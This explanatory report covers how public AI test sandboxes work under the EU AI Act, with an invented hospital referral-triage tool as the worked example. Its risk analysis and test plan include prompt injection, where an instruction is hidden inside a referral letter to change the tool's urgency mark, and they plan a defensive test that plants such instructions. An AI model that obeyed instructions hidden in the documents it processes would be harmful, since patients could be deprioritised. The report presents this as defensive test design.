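# Running a public AI test sandbox: how to assess accuracy, robustness, trustworthiness and cybersecurity, and how to measure risk before deployment

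## What an AI test sandbox is and what it is asked to do

An AI test sandbox is a supervised environment in which specialists examine an AI system before its developer sells it or anyone relies on it. The developer brings a product, such as software that screens job applications or reads X-rays, and the specialists find out how often it errs, what makes it err and how much harm the errors could do. In a public sandbox, a government body or an organisation working on its behalf does this for a public purpose. The idea came from finance, where regulators began in the mid-2010s to let firms try new products on a limited number of customers under observation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Britain and Singapore run facilities with similar aims, and New York State is about to open one.

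### Three meanings of the word

Lawyers, test engineers and programmers all use the word "sandbox", and they mean different things by it.

For a lawyer, a sandbox is an arrangement between a company and a regulator. The AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, defines it as a "controlled framework set up by a competent authority" in which companies can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, where appropriate in real-world conditions. The arrangement lasts for a limited time and follows a written plan that both sides agree on. In some sectors the regulator may also loosen particular rules during that time. EU member states kept this option open when they agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).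 A start-up and an authority might spend most of a project in meetings, working out which legal duties apply to a product, and run few tests on it.

To test engineers, a sandbox is an environment that produces evidence, with test data, computers, scoring software and people who know how to use them. *The Sandbox Configurator* (2025) proposes an open-source framework for setting up such environments, starting from the legal requirements and working towards the tests. The authority would get a structured procedure for applying the law, technical experts could add their own evaluation methods, and the company could see how to comply. The quality of the evidence would still depend on the tests the experts added.

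Programmers have used the word "sandbox" longest, for an enclosure in which a program runs with restricted access to files, the network and the rest of the machine. Web browsers, for example, run the code of every page in a sandbox. Isolation alone does not measure how an AI system behaves, but testers need it too, because a system that can send messages or run commands should not be able to reach real records while they try to make it fail.

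A good facility combines all three, but each can exist without the others. So a company that advertises that its product "went through a sandbox" may mean that lawyers discussed the product, that testers measured it, or only that engineers kept it off the network.

In this report, a *regulatory sandbox* is a time-limited arrangement in which a provider develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision. The *provider* is the company or body that develops the system and intends to market or use it, and the *competent authority* is the public body that supervises. A *test facility* is the organisation, staff and equipment that carry out tests on AI systems for a public purpose. The *system under test* is the whole product, including its model, data sources, interface and safeguards, because the same model can behave well with one company's filters and badly with another's.

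### Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, trustworthiness and risk

*Accuracy* is how closely a system's outputs match the right answers when people use it as intended. A bathroom scale is accurate if it shows 70 kilograms when a 70-kilogram person steps on it. Just as checking the scale requires a weight of known mass, checking an AI system requires a *reference answer* for each test item, which is the answer testers treat as correct when they score it. For many tasks, the reference answer is an expert's opinion that other experts may not share.

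*Robustness* is how well a system keeps performing when conditions change. The same scale may give a wrong reading on a thick carpet or with a weak battery. A system's *operating conditions* are the users, inputs, equipment and setting it is meant for. A robustness test checks performance at the limits of these conditions and some way beyond them.

*Cybersecurity* is how well the system withstands people who try to make it fail or get at its data. A system can be robust to difficult conditions and still be insecure, because attackers look for weak points and keep trying. You can therefore learn little about security from averages, since a system that blocks nineteen out of twenty attacks may still be breached by the one it misses.

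*Trustworthiness* is the broadest of these terms and the least settled. It concerns whether people have good grounds to rely on a system, which is different from whether they do trust it, since people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Parents choosing a babysitter care whether the children get their supper on time, but also whether the sitter treats them alike, reports honestly on the evening and phones when something goes wrong. For an AI system, the corresponding questions are about fairness, human oversight, explanation and privacy. Some frameworks, including that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also include accuracy and security under the term. There is no single scale for trustworthiness, so a facility has to test its parts separately.

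*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as ice on a doorstep. The risk depends on how many people use the step and how badly a fall would injure them, so the same ice is a greater risk outside a nursing home than outside a shed. The risk that remains after someone spreads salt is the *residual risk*. For the same reason, a test facility can measure an AI system's errors on its own premises but cannot estimate the risk without facts about the place where people will use the system.

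### What EU law requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that covers uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, along with AI in certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it gives no numbers. Someone has to set the level case by case, because one that is appropriate for a system that marks exams may be far too low for one that doses a drug. Article 15 does not list trustworthiness, although other articles cover parts of it, such as human oversight and data quality.

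Article 58 of the AI Act, *Detailed Arrangements For, and Functioning Of, AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, requires the European Commission's detailed rules to ensure that sandboxes "facilitate the development of tools and infrastructure" for testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining aspects of AI systems "such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" (paragraph 2(i)). The same provision covers measures to reduce risks to fundamental rights and society. This is a duty to help create the means of testing, which is weaker than a duty to test every product that enters a sandbox. Article 57 adds that authorities must provide guidance, supervision and support "as appropriate" to identify risks, carry out testing and find out whether safeguards work (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*).

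The Commission adopted its detailed rules as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, includes the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Recital 18 encourages authorities "to offer or refer to digital, physical or hybrid testing infrastructure". The matching recital in the December 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), had no such sentence, so the Commission strengthened the role of testing between the two versions. Recital 14 makes a related change to the choice of participants by letting an authority count a provider's lack of a testing environment as a reason to admit it. But recitals are not binding by themselves, and "refer to" allows an authority with no laboratory to send the provider to somebody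 else's. National sandboxes will probably differ considerably in how much they measure. Completing a sandbox project does not give a provider permission to sell the system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products already covered by safety law.

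The new timetable is tight for stand-alone systems. Article 58 gives an authority up to three months to decide on an application. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and a provider applies that day, the authority may not decide until early November 2027. That leaves a month before the duties begin, which is too short for most serious test programmes. Providers in countries that open a sandbox early have an advantage. Providers whose systems form part of a regulated product have most of an extra year before their duties begin.

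The Omnibus also added another way to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. A high-risk system is deemed to meet it if the system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Union's law on the security of products with digital elements, and meets certain conditions in that act. A provider may therefore come to a test facility with this legal requirement already met, but that does not show whether an attacker can still get into the system.

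### The kinds of facility that exist

The AI Act prescribes national regulatory sandboxes. It also obliges the Commission to build a single interface where interested parties can find the relevant information on all the sandboxes and interact with them, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes. In Germany, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the purpose of a sandbox mainly in legal terms in its *AI regulatory sandboxes*. Businesses bring new and complex legal questions, and the authority helps them make their systems comply with the law before launch. Testing in real-world conditions is possible but optional.

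The EU's four Testing and Experimentation Facilities are closer to laboratories, large sites where any technology provider in Europe can try out AI software and machines in realistic surroundings. The European Commission and the member states fund them jointly, with budgets of €40 million to €60 million per project and more than €220 million in total. One serves farming and food (agrifoodTEF), one health care (TEF-Health), one manufacturing (AI-MATTERS) and one cities (CitCom.ai). They take products at Technology Readiness Levels 6 to 8 on the usual nine-level scale, from a working prototype to a finished system that has passed its trials. The facilities do not regulate anyone, but the Commission expects them to support the national sandboxes by supplying equipment and technical help while the authority supervises. For a small country, this arrangement is probably the most realistic way to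 get serious measurements.

Singapore's infocomm and media regulator and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Sandbox in 2025. It matches private, specialist testing firms with companies that are deploying AI applications. One aim is to learn which tests make sense for real products.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI in medical devices. On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, extended the programme to mental health. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that medical device rules may cover some of these chatbots and not others. The regulators want to find out what evidence they should require for such products, so this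 kind of sandbox tests their own methods as well as the products.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced on 10 November 2026 that New York will open its own facility for a different kind of AI, "frontier" systems, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research will test these systems independently, do scientific research and train safety experts. Hochul had first announced the centre in January, with a $30 million donation from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and others. It is based at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus, according to Daws (2026), in *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*. A general-purpose model has no single set of operating conditions, because people use it for everything from doing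 homework to hacking computers. Testers at the centre therefore have to find out what the model can do, whereas a hospital or a factory can test whether a product does one job well enough.

### An invented example: sorting referral letters

A hospital receives 50,000 referral letters a year from family doctors and other clinics, of which 5,000 are truly urgent. A company offers the hospital a tool built on a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from very large amounts of text. The tool reads each letter and marks it urgent or routine. A clerk sees the mark and can overrule it. The hospital, the company and all the figures are invented, but the task is ordinary and small enough to calculate with.

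Over 250 working days, the figures come to about 200 letters a day, 20 of them urgent. If the tool marks a routine letter urgent, a specialist loses some time, but if it marks an urgent letter routine and the clerk does not notice, a patient with a suspected tumour may wait for months. The hazard is the misclassified letter, and the harm is whatever happens to the patient during the wait.

The same tool can be tested for robustness, cybersecurity and trustworthiness. Robustness concerns how well it copes with changes such as a clinic's new referral form or a crooked scan. Cybersecurity matters because someone who wants to jump the queue could hide an instruction to the model in the text of a letter. And if the tool does worse on letters from doctors who write in a second language, or if the clerk is too busy ever to overrule it, the hospital has less reason to trust it than its overall score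 suggests. The system under test therefore includes the clerk's screen and the overrule button as well as the model.

It is unclear whether this tool is legally high-risk. The company could argue that it only saves clerks' time, and the Omnibus excludes systems from the class of "safety components" if they serve only purposes such as service efficiency or automation. But the next paragraph of the Omnibus brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and overlooking an urgent letter plausibly would. The answer then depends largely on whether the tool counts as a medical device, or part of one, that needs an outside assessment. If it does, the high-risk duties apply to it from 2 August 2028. The AI Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes sorting referral letters. The implementing regulation's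 recitals, in Europalov's copy, reserve sandbox places chiefly for projects that raise this kind of legal uncertainty, so the company would have a good case for admission.

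## Listing possible failures and writing the test plan

When the company brings its referral tool to a test facility, the testers first have to learn what the tool does and for whom. They then have to work out how it could fail, choose tests that would expose those failures, and decide what result would be good enough. They put all of this in a test plan before running any tests. A gap in the plan is hard to notice later, because a report on the tests they ran looks complete even if they missed a test the tool needed.

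### The intake profile

The testers start with an intake profile, a description of the system under test that fits on a page or two. For the referral tool it could read as follows:

- Purpose: to mark each referral letter urgent or routine.
- Users: the hospital's clerks.
- People affected: the patients, who never see the tool, and the doctors who write and receive the letters.
- Operating conditions: about 200 letters a day, typed or scanned, from many different clinics.
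- Components: the software that turns scans into text, the language model, the company's instructions to the model, the clerk's screen and the overrule button.
- Access: what the company lets the testers see and run.

Much of this information has to come from the provider. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider document the system's architecture, data flows and operational boundaries, and that technical experts check the documents. The check matters because a provider benefits from describing narrower operating conditions to the testers than to its customers. If the provider advertises that the tool reads handwriting but the profile covers only typed letters, the testers should ask which is right.

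The people affected by a system are easy to overlook. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Sandbox Configurator in which a language model writes the profile from a questionnaire. During internal use, the profile sometimes named the wrong sector or left out affected groups, and users had to correct it by hand. The developers have not measured how often this happens. If a group is left off the list, such as patients whose doctors write in a second language, testers won't check whether the system being tested serves that group worse.

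### What each level of access lets testers find

Testers who have access only to the interface can send letters in and read the marks that come out, as a customer can. This lets them count errors, compare clean and crooked scans of the same letter, and hide instructions in a letter's text, but it seldom lets them explain an error. If the tool marks an urgent letter as routine, the scanning software may have lost a page, the model may have misread a sentence, or the company's instructions may have defined "urgent" badly, and testers cannot tell from outside which of these happened. They also cannot be sure that the company has not replaced the model partway through the tests.

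Logs are the system's records of each step: the text from the scan, the instructions to the model, the model's full answer, the software versions and every click of the overrule button. Testers can use them to find the step that caused an error in handling a letter. They can also check how often clerks overrule the tool and whether they still open the letters late in the afternoon. Logs from real use contain patients' data, so the testers may have to work inside the hospital. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues therefore list the ability to run entirely within the provider's own environment as a requirement for testing software.

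Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Testers with a copy can keep one version fixed, run it without the company's filters to see how much the product relies on them, and calculate which small changes to a letter are most likely to flip the mark. They can also retrain the model slightly to find out whether an unwanted behaviour is gone or just harder to trigger. But testers can't learn anything about the scanner or the clerk's screen from the weights, and the facility has to guard the weights because they are valuable to thieves.

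Many companies cannot share model weights because they rent a model from a larger developer and have only interface access. The company behind the referral tool could be one of them. For a product that sorts letters, testers can probably answer most questions using the interface and full logs. They have a stronger case for requesting weights when they examine a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon. The plan should state which failures testers cannot check for with the level of access they have.

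### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers in older industries use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find possible failures on paper. A team lists every component or step, asks how each could fail and traces what would follow. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among the methods that builders of language-model products could borrow. For the referral tool, a team might note that the scanning software could drop the second page of a letter. If that page mentions weight loss and bleeding, the model receives only a request for an appointment and marks the referral as routine.

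Hospitals can apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI with little change to the method. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* treats an AI system as one more step in a clinical workflow and traces a faulty prediction to a hardware failure, a model that is not robust, or improper input. It scores each cause on how often it occurs, how severe its effects are and how hard it is to detect. Hardware failure was a minor concern because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it. The non-robust model ranked highest, largely because staff would be very unlikely to notice its errors.

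That ranking is plausible, but "non-robust model" is a single row that doesn't show which scans or patients the model fails on. Unlike a pump, which has a limited number of ways to break, a language model can go wrong on any letter for reasons nobody listed. The team can use an FMEA to decide where to test, but only testing can identify the specific failures that belong in the row.

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reviews several cases in which radiotherapy teams used FMEA to improve software that outlines tumours and plans the radiation dose. Kisling and colleagues analysed an automated planning tool with the usual manual quality checks, then again with automatic checks built in. The automatic checks lowered both the highest and the average risk scores. Nealon and colleagues used their list of failures to change the software's interface, the quality checks and the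 user training.

Listing possible failures is slow and depends on the experience of the people doing it. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) therefore had medical physicists, quality engineers and software developers use four language models to look for failures that experts had missed in a radiotherapy planning tool. A test facility could do the same cheaply, but someone would still have to judge whether each suggested failure could really happen.

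### Why multiplying the scores misleads

Teams usually multiply the three FMEA scores (severity, occurrence and detectability) to get a "risk priority number". Multiplying the scores does not make the result an objective basis for comparing risks, although *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, which uses scales of 1 to 10, treats it as one.

The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank categories without fixing the distances between them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* gives the example of a doctor who rates a patient's improvement from 1 to 5. A 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning.

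In the medical FMEA above, human error in interpreting the data scores 3 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 4 for detection, while faulty AI output scores 6, 10 and 2. Both products are 120. If the team had numbered its detection categories 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, the categories would be in the same order, but the product for human error would rise to 150. Human error would then rank above faulty AI output, even though neither risk had changed.

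*Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs* adds that cautious assessors give higher scores than optimistic ones, and that equal weights can give a rare catastrophe the same number as a frequent nuisance. It still supports using the number to compare the same process before and after a change. That is reasonable if one score falls and the other two don't change, because any numbering of the categories would then show an improvement. The size of the improvement is still meaningless, and the same caution applies to the falling average in Kisling and colleagues' study.

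A simpler objection for a test plan is that the occurrence score is a guess at how often the system fails, which the tests are meant to find out. If a team drops a severe failure from the plan because it guessed "rare", the tests won't show whether the guess was wrong. It is better to keep the three scores separate, sort the failures by severity and test everything near the top.

### Fault trees

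FMEA has a blind spot for combinations, since the team examines one failure at a time. To build a fault tree, analysts begin with one event they want to prevent and work down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Part of the tree for the referral tool looks like this:

- An urgent letter waits in the routine queue. This takes both of the following:
  - The tool marks the letter routine, for any of these reasons:
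    - The scanning software loses a page.
    - The model misjudges the text.
    - The letter contains a hidden instruction.
  - The clerk leaves the mark as it is, for any of these reasons:
    - The clerk does not open the letter.
    - The clerk reads it but trusts the tool.
    - The decisive page is missing on the clerk's screen too.

The lost page appears in both branches, so one fault can make both the tool and the clerk fail. If each fails on one letter in ten, both fail on one letter in a hundred when the failures are unrelated, but on one in ten when they always share a cause. A provider that presents the clerk as a safeguard against the tool's errors is usually assuming that the failures are unrelated, and testers should check this assumption.

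In a fault tree, engineers can split a mechanical failure into smaller causes until they reach parts with known failure rates, such as a seal or a valve. An AI failure such as "the model misjudges the text" can't be split into parts like these, so its rate has to come from tests.

Analysts also have to think of the top event themselves, and some are easy to forget. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI in health care, participants worried about "failure cascades", in which a hospital has redesigned its care around an AI system and the system suddenly stops or the company behind it closes. A second tree for the referral tool would therefore start from "nobody sorts the letters". One of its branches would be that the clerks no longer know how to sort them by hand.

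### System-theoretic process analysis

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that, with AI, a loss can also occur when every component works properly. Suppose a family doctor sends a routine letter and, a week later, a second one with alarming test results. The tool correctly marks the second letter urgent. But the clerk, following the hospital's procedure, files it with a case that already has an appointment, so the patient is not seen any sooner.

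System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such cases. Its originator, Nancy Leveson, explains accidents by inadequate control over a system instead of by chains of broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, divides it into five steps. For the referral tool they would go as follows:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that can lead to them. The loss is harm to a patient who waits too long. The hazard is an urgent letter in the routine queue that nobody is due to look at again.
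2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The tool sets the mark, the clerk can overrule it and a manager can switch the tool off. The clerk gets information from the screen, and the manager gets it from complaints, often months late.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, which are commands (or missing commands) that would lead to the hazard in some situation.
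4. Work out why each of them might occur.
5. Turn the answers into safety requirements.

Most of the discoveries come in step 3. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to check for every command: nobody gives it, someone gives it and it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong duration. The clerk may fail to overrule a wrong mark, overrule a correct one, or act after the appointments have gone out. Duration hardly matters for a click, but it matters for the manager's off switch, because the errors resume if the manager turns the tool back on before the company has fixed a fault.

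*From Algorithm to Bedside* argues that many more hospital AI tools fail because of bad implementation than because of a weak model. The output arrives too late, staff have to search for it in the patient's record, or alerts come so often that people stop noticing them. A team that listed only software parts in its FMEA would miss these failures.

Writing the requirements in step 5 is fairly mechanical. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns each hazard into a constraint, which states a condition the system must never enter. For the referral tool, the constraint could be that no letter stays in the routine queue unless a person has read it, and testers can check that directly.

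STPA assumes the worst case and gives no probabilities, so its lists grow long. The frontier AI analysis found several unsafe actions per command, and in step 3 the analysts do not yet consider whether a safeguard exists. The method also fits engineered components better than trained networks, as *RL-STPA* acknowledges. An engineer can read the rule that makes a thermostat turn off the heating, but nobody wrote a rule for when a language model calls a letter routine. Step 4 therefore often concludes that the behaviour has to be tested. The analysis also leaves out people missing from the diagram, such as the receptionist who takes calls from worried patients.

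A facility with little time should probably start with STPA for any product that people supervise, use FMEA for the path the data takes, and draw a fault tree only for the one or two worst events.

### Learning from past incidents

These methods depend on what their users can imagine, and records of real failures can fill some of the gaps. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes i-SART, a prototype that gathers failures from many FMEA studies in one database, sorted by workflow step, and lets staff submit new ones. Radiotherapy professionals in several countries rated it useful, but its developers have not yet shown that it improves risk analysis.

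For the referral tool, the best source is the hospital's own complaints file, including letters that clerks sorted wrongly before the tool existed. Once the names are removed, these letters can go straight into the test set. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database cover far more products, but they rely heavily on press reports. You can't calculate a failure rate from any of these records, because nobody counts the uses that went well and unnoticed failures aren't recorded.

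### From hazards to pass marks

The testers can now turn hazards into tests. In the invented example, they choose four tests covering accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The pass marks for these tests are also invented.

| Hazard | Test | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent letter gets a routine mark | Run the tool on letters that specialists have already sorted | Sensitivity, the share of truly urgent letters that the tool marks urgent | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 90% |
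| The tool misses more urgent letters when a form or scan changes | Run the same letters as clean copies, as crooked scans and on new forms | Drop in sensitivity compared with the clean copies | At most 5 percentage points for any change |
| A hidden instruction changes a mark | Plant instructions in letters, in various wordings and places | Number of letters whose mark changes | None |
| A clerk accepts a wrong mark | Give clerks a normal day's letters with some wrong marks among them | Share of the wrong marks that clerks correct | At least half |

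The main pass mark is for sensitivity. At exactly 90% sensitivity, the tool would mark 500 of the 5,000 urgent letters as routine each year, or two every working day, before any clerk intervenes. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many urgent letters the clerks miss now. The lower end of the confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the test result, must reach the pass mark, so that a company is unlikely to pass by luck on a handful of letters.

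A tool that marked every letter urgent would also pass this test, but it would send the specialists 45,000 routine letters a year as urgent. The plan therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, which the hospital can work out from the number of extra letters its specialists have time to read.

The pass marks have to be final before anyone sees a result. If the tool falls just short after months of work, everyone involved can find a reason why a slightly lower threshold was always sensible, or why the dozen hardest letters should not count. A company could also try ten measures and report the one that looks best. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance for the same reason. The marks will differ between projects, as Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues note, but each project can still fix its own at the start.

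Article 15 leaves the pass marks open, so somebody has to choose them. The provider should not, because it wants to pass. The testers know what they can measure but not how much harm a missed tumour does. The hospital's doctors do know, but the hospital may be counting on the savings from the system. The best arrangement is probably for doctors and patients' representatives to propose the marks, for the testers to confirm that they have enough letters to check them, and for the competent authority to decide. The provider can comment, and the testers should keep its comments on file.

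### When the provider helps choose the tests

Keeping the provider out of the choice of tests is harder. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues have the provider and the technical experts define the test objectives together, and let the provider run the tests under the experts' guidance. This is reasonable because the provider knows the product best and takes part voluntarily. But the company behind the referral tool might suggest testing only typed letters, arguing that most clinics send those. The figures in the report would all be true, but the tool would look better than it is. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues describe this as looking favourable "through omission rather than misreporting".

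In the framework, the technical tester selects the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can require a minimum set. The software is designed to record the selection and include it in the report, so that the authority can see what was not tested. The developers concede that this reduces the conflict of interest but does not resolve it.

Readers need something to compare the selection with. When the developers described the framework's catalogue, it held ten test tools covering language-model safety and conventional machine learning. None of them tests for the clerk who stops reading letters, so a list of the unused tools would omit that failure. In the framework's pilot project, a start-up's assistant for writing data protection assessments was tested for resistance to malicious prompts and for how well it did its job with different models and languages. Both tests were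 sensible choices, but neither shows whether users notice the assistant's mistakes.

The hazard list is a better standard for judging the test plan than a catalogue. For each hazard, the report can describe the test or explain why there was none. Readers still need to know enough to see that a missing test on scanned letters matters more than a missing test on energy use, and many will read only the summary. Disclosing that nobody tried hidden instructions also doesn't make patients safer. Authorities should therefore use their power to set a minimum by requiring a test for every hazard on the list that could cause serious harm.

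### How the test plan fits into the sandbox plan

If the tests are part of a regulatory sandbox, the provider and the authority must also agree on a sandbox plan. In the AI Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, this document describes the "objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements" of the activities. The European Commission's December 2025 draft of the detailed rules lists the minimum contents:

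- information about the applicant and the system
- a timeline with an end date
- the objectives and scope of the activities
- the legal requirements that the project covers
- whether the system processes personal data, and whether the data protection authority needs to be involved
- safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, where the risks call for them
- a plan for any testing in real-world conditions

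The draft's list only partly overlaps with a test plan. The intake profile would supply the information about the system, and the hazard list would help with the safeguards. But the draft does not require a plan to state its measures, pass marks, access levels or omitted tests, so the two sides could sign a valid plan without any of them. The word "methodology" in the Act gives an authority room to demand more.

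The simplest solution is to attach the test plan as an annex. This is probably also safer than rewriting the form because, under the recitals of the adopted regulation (in Europalov's copy), authorities should adjust the EU's common templates only where strictly necessary.

Under the draft, the authority evaluates a finished project against the objectives in the sandbox plan. An objective such as "explore the robustness of the tool" would give the authority little to evaluate, whereas a table of pass marks would let it determine clearly whether the project had met its objectives. The authority could also suspend a project if the participant breached the plan's conditions and no remedy was possible.

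Both sides may agree to change the plan while the project runs. This helps when the company replaces a component, but it would also let both sides lower a pass mark. The annex should therefore rule out changes to pass marks once the testers have seen any results, and give the date and reason for every earlier change. It must not include the test letters, because the provider receives a copy of the plan and could tune its tool to them.

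## Setting up hardware, software, test data and isolation

The four tests planned for the referral tool need letters that specialists have already sorted, software that sends the letters to the tool and scores its marks, and a database for the results. The tests must also be isolated so that a test letter never books a real appointment. A laptop and a spreadsheet might be enough for one small product, but a facility that tests many products needs a more durable setup, because an authority may have to rely on a result years later, after the tester who produced it has left.

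### Eleven requirements for a test environment

Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues list 11 requirements for such an environment. They drew them from Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act, from talks with authorities and EU-funded bodies, and from their own work as testers in a pilot project. Grouped by purpose, the requirements are:

| Purpose | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Testers choose the tests, measures and thresholds for each project | A tool that sorts letters and one that screens job applicants fail differently |
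| | The environment accepts outside tools, benchmarks and datasets | No single tool covers everything an authority may ask about |
| | Outsiders can add tests without changing the core software | No single team can foresee what every sector needs |
| Data handling | The environment also runs on the provider's premises | Hospitals and banks often cannot let data leave |
| | All results go into one database in a common format | Testers can compare and trace them |
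| Access rights | Each party sees only what its role allows | A provider should not read the authority's internal discussions |
| Audit trail | A log reveals later changes to data, code, settings or results | The authority can check that nobody altered the evidence |
| | The core software is open source | The authority can see how the software produced a score |
| Reporting | Each profession gets its own view of the results | A lawyer and an engineer need different details |
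| | The software writes reports for different readers from the same results | The public summary cannot contradict the confidential version |
| Security | Security controls protect the environment itself | It holds valuable data about products and their weaknesses |

The list is sensible, but its length has no special significance. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues had earlier split a sandbox project into 29 activities and derived 15 requirements from them. Some entries are also choices that the law leaves open. For example, the demand for open-source software came from the consultations, and an authority could instead inspect closed software under a contract.

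Article 58(2)(i) gives little legal support for a common format. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues read it as giving the EU's AI Office the task of collecting aggregated findings from the sandboxes, but Article 58 does not say this. The paragraph mentions "regulatory learning" only to describe which properties the testing tools should examine. Article 57 is a better basis for keeping comparable records, because it requires authorities to report every year on the results of their sandboxes. A facility also has its own reasons to keep them, such as comparing a new version of the referral tool with the old one.

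The 11 requirements protect the environment from intruders and the evidence from tampering, but none is about containing the system under test. That is enough for a tool that only marks letters, but not for a system that can browse the web or send messages.

### How the Sandbox Configurator works

The Sandbox Configurator is its developers' attempt to meet the 11 requirements. After a tester fills in its questionnaire and picks the tests, the software assembles a test environment from those choices.

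The tests come from a catalogue. Its tools for language models assess bias, performance in several languages, resistance to malicious prompts, answers based on retrieved documents, and the safety of systems that act on their own. The tools for conventional machine learning cover tasks such as classification and detecting data drift. Testers search the catalogue by hand, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know the field.

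To add a test tool, its developer has to fulfil a "plug-in contract" with four conditions:

1. The tool responds to a standard set of commands.
2. It translates its results into the common format.
3. It comes with a template for presenting the results in a report.
4. Its documentation gives the range, unit and, where there is one, the formula of every measure.

Suppose one testing tool reports that the referral tool has a sensitivity of 0.93, and another reports that it missed 7 of 100 urgent letters. Under the second condition, the database stores both results as the same measure, along with the dataset and settings. The developers based this shared data model on an industry standard for recording measurements and added fields for AI systems and legal requirements. It has worked for the ten tools in the catalogue so far. A common format does not make the results comparable, though, because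 one hospital's letters may be easier to sort than another's.

The execution engine runs the tests. It connects to the system under test, saves the settings so that someone can repeat the run, and keeps passwords away from the other components.

The log uses a database that accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. The database calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry, then combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing even one digit in an old result changes the final fingerprint, so an authority that received the original on the day of the test can detect the change. If only the facility holds the fingerprint, a dishonest employee could rewrite the log and replace the fingerprint too. An authority also can't tell from the log whether an entry was true when it was recorded,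 or whether anyone ran extra tests outside the software. In the current release, the log covers only the execution engine and the screen where the parties view and discuss results.

Finally, a report generator fills the templates with results from the database. The testers can produce a confidential version, a public summary and a file for the regulator. These go to the authority as evidence for its exit report, the official record of what the parties did and learned in the project.

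The developers still have to decide who should vouch for tests that outsiders contribute. Their own team currently checks every tool, and they plan to add a "verified" tier and an open "community" tier. But checking that a tool runs safely is easier than checking that it measures what Article 15 requires, and they do not know which authority should do the second check.

### Other tools a facility could use

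A facility can use alternatives to the Configurator. AI Verify comes from Singapore, HELM is a Stanford project for comparing language models, and COMPL-AI is a set of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) based on a technical reading of the AI Act. PARMA is a design for assessments that involve several parties. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Dioptra, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are open-source tools that testers can adapt to their own experiments.

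| Tool | What it provides | What a facility would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Automatic tests, checks of the provider's procedures, and reports | A way to combine its results with those of unrelated tools |
| COMPL-AI | 27 benchmarks for language models, linked to 18 technical requirements | Tests of whole products and of other kinds of AI |
| HELM | Standard conditions for measuring accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity | Tests for the product's particular use, and separate access for each party |
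| PARMA | A plan for repeatable assessments by several parties | The software |
| Inspect | Building blocks for language-model tests, closed-off containers for running code, and detailed logs | Access rights and reports suited to a regulator |
| Dioptra | A test bed for repeatable experiments on machine-learning models, especially under attack | Tests of the product's users and surroundings |
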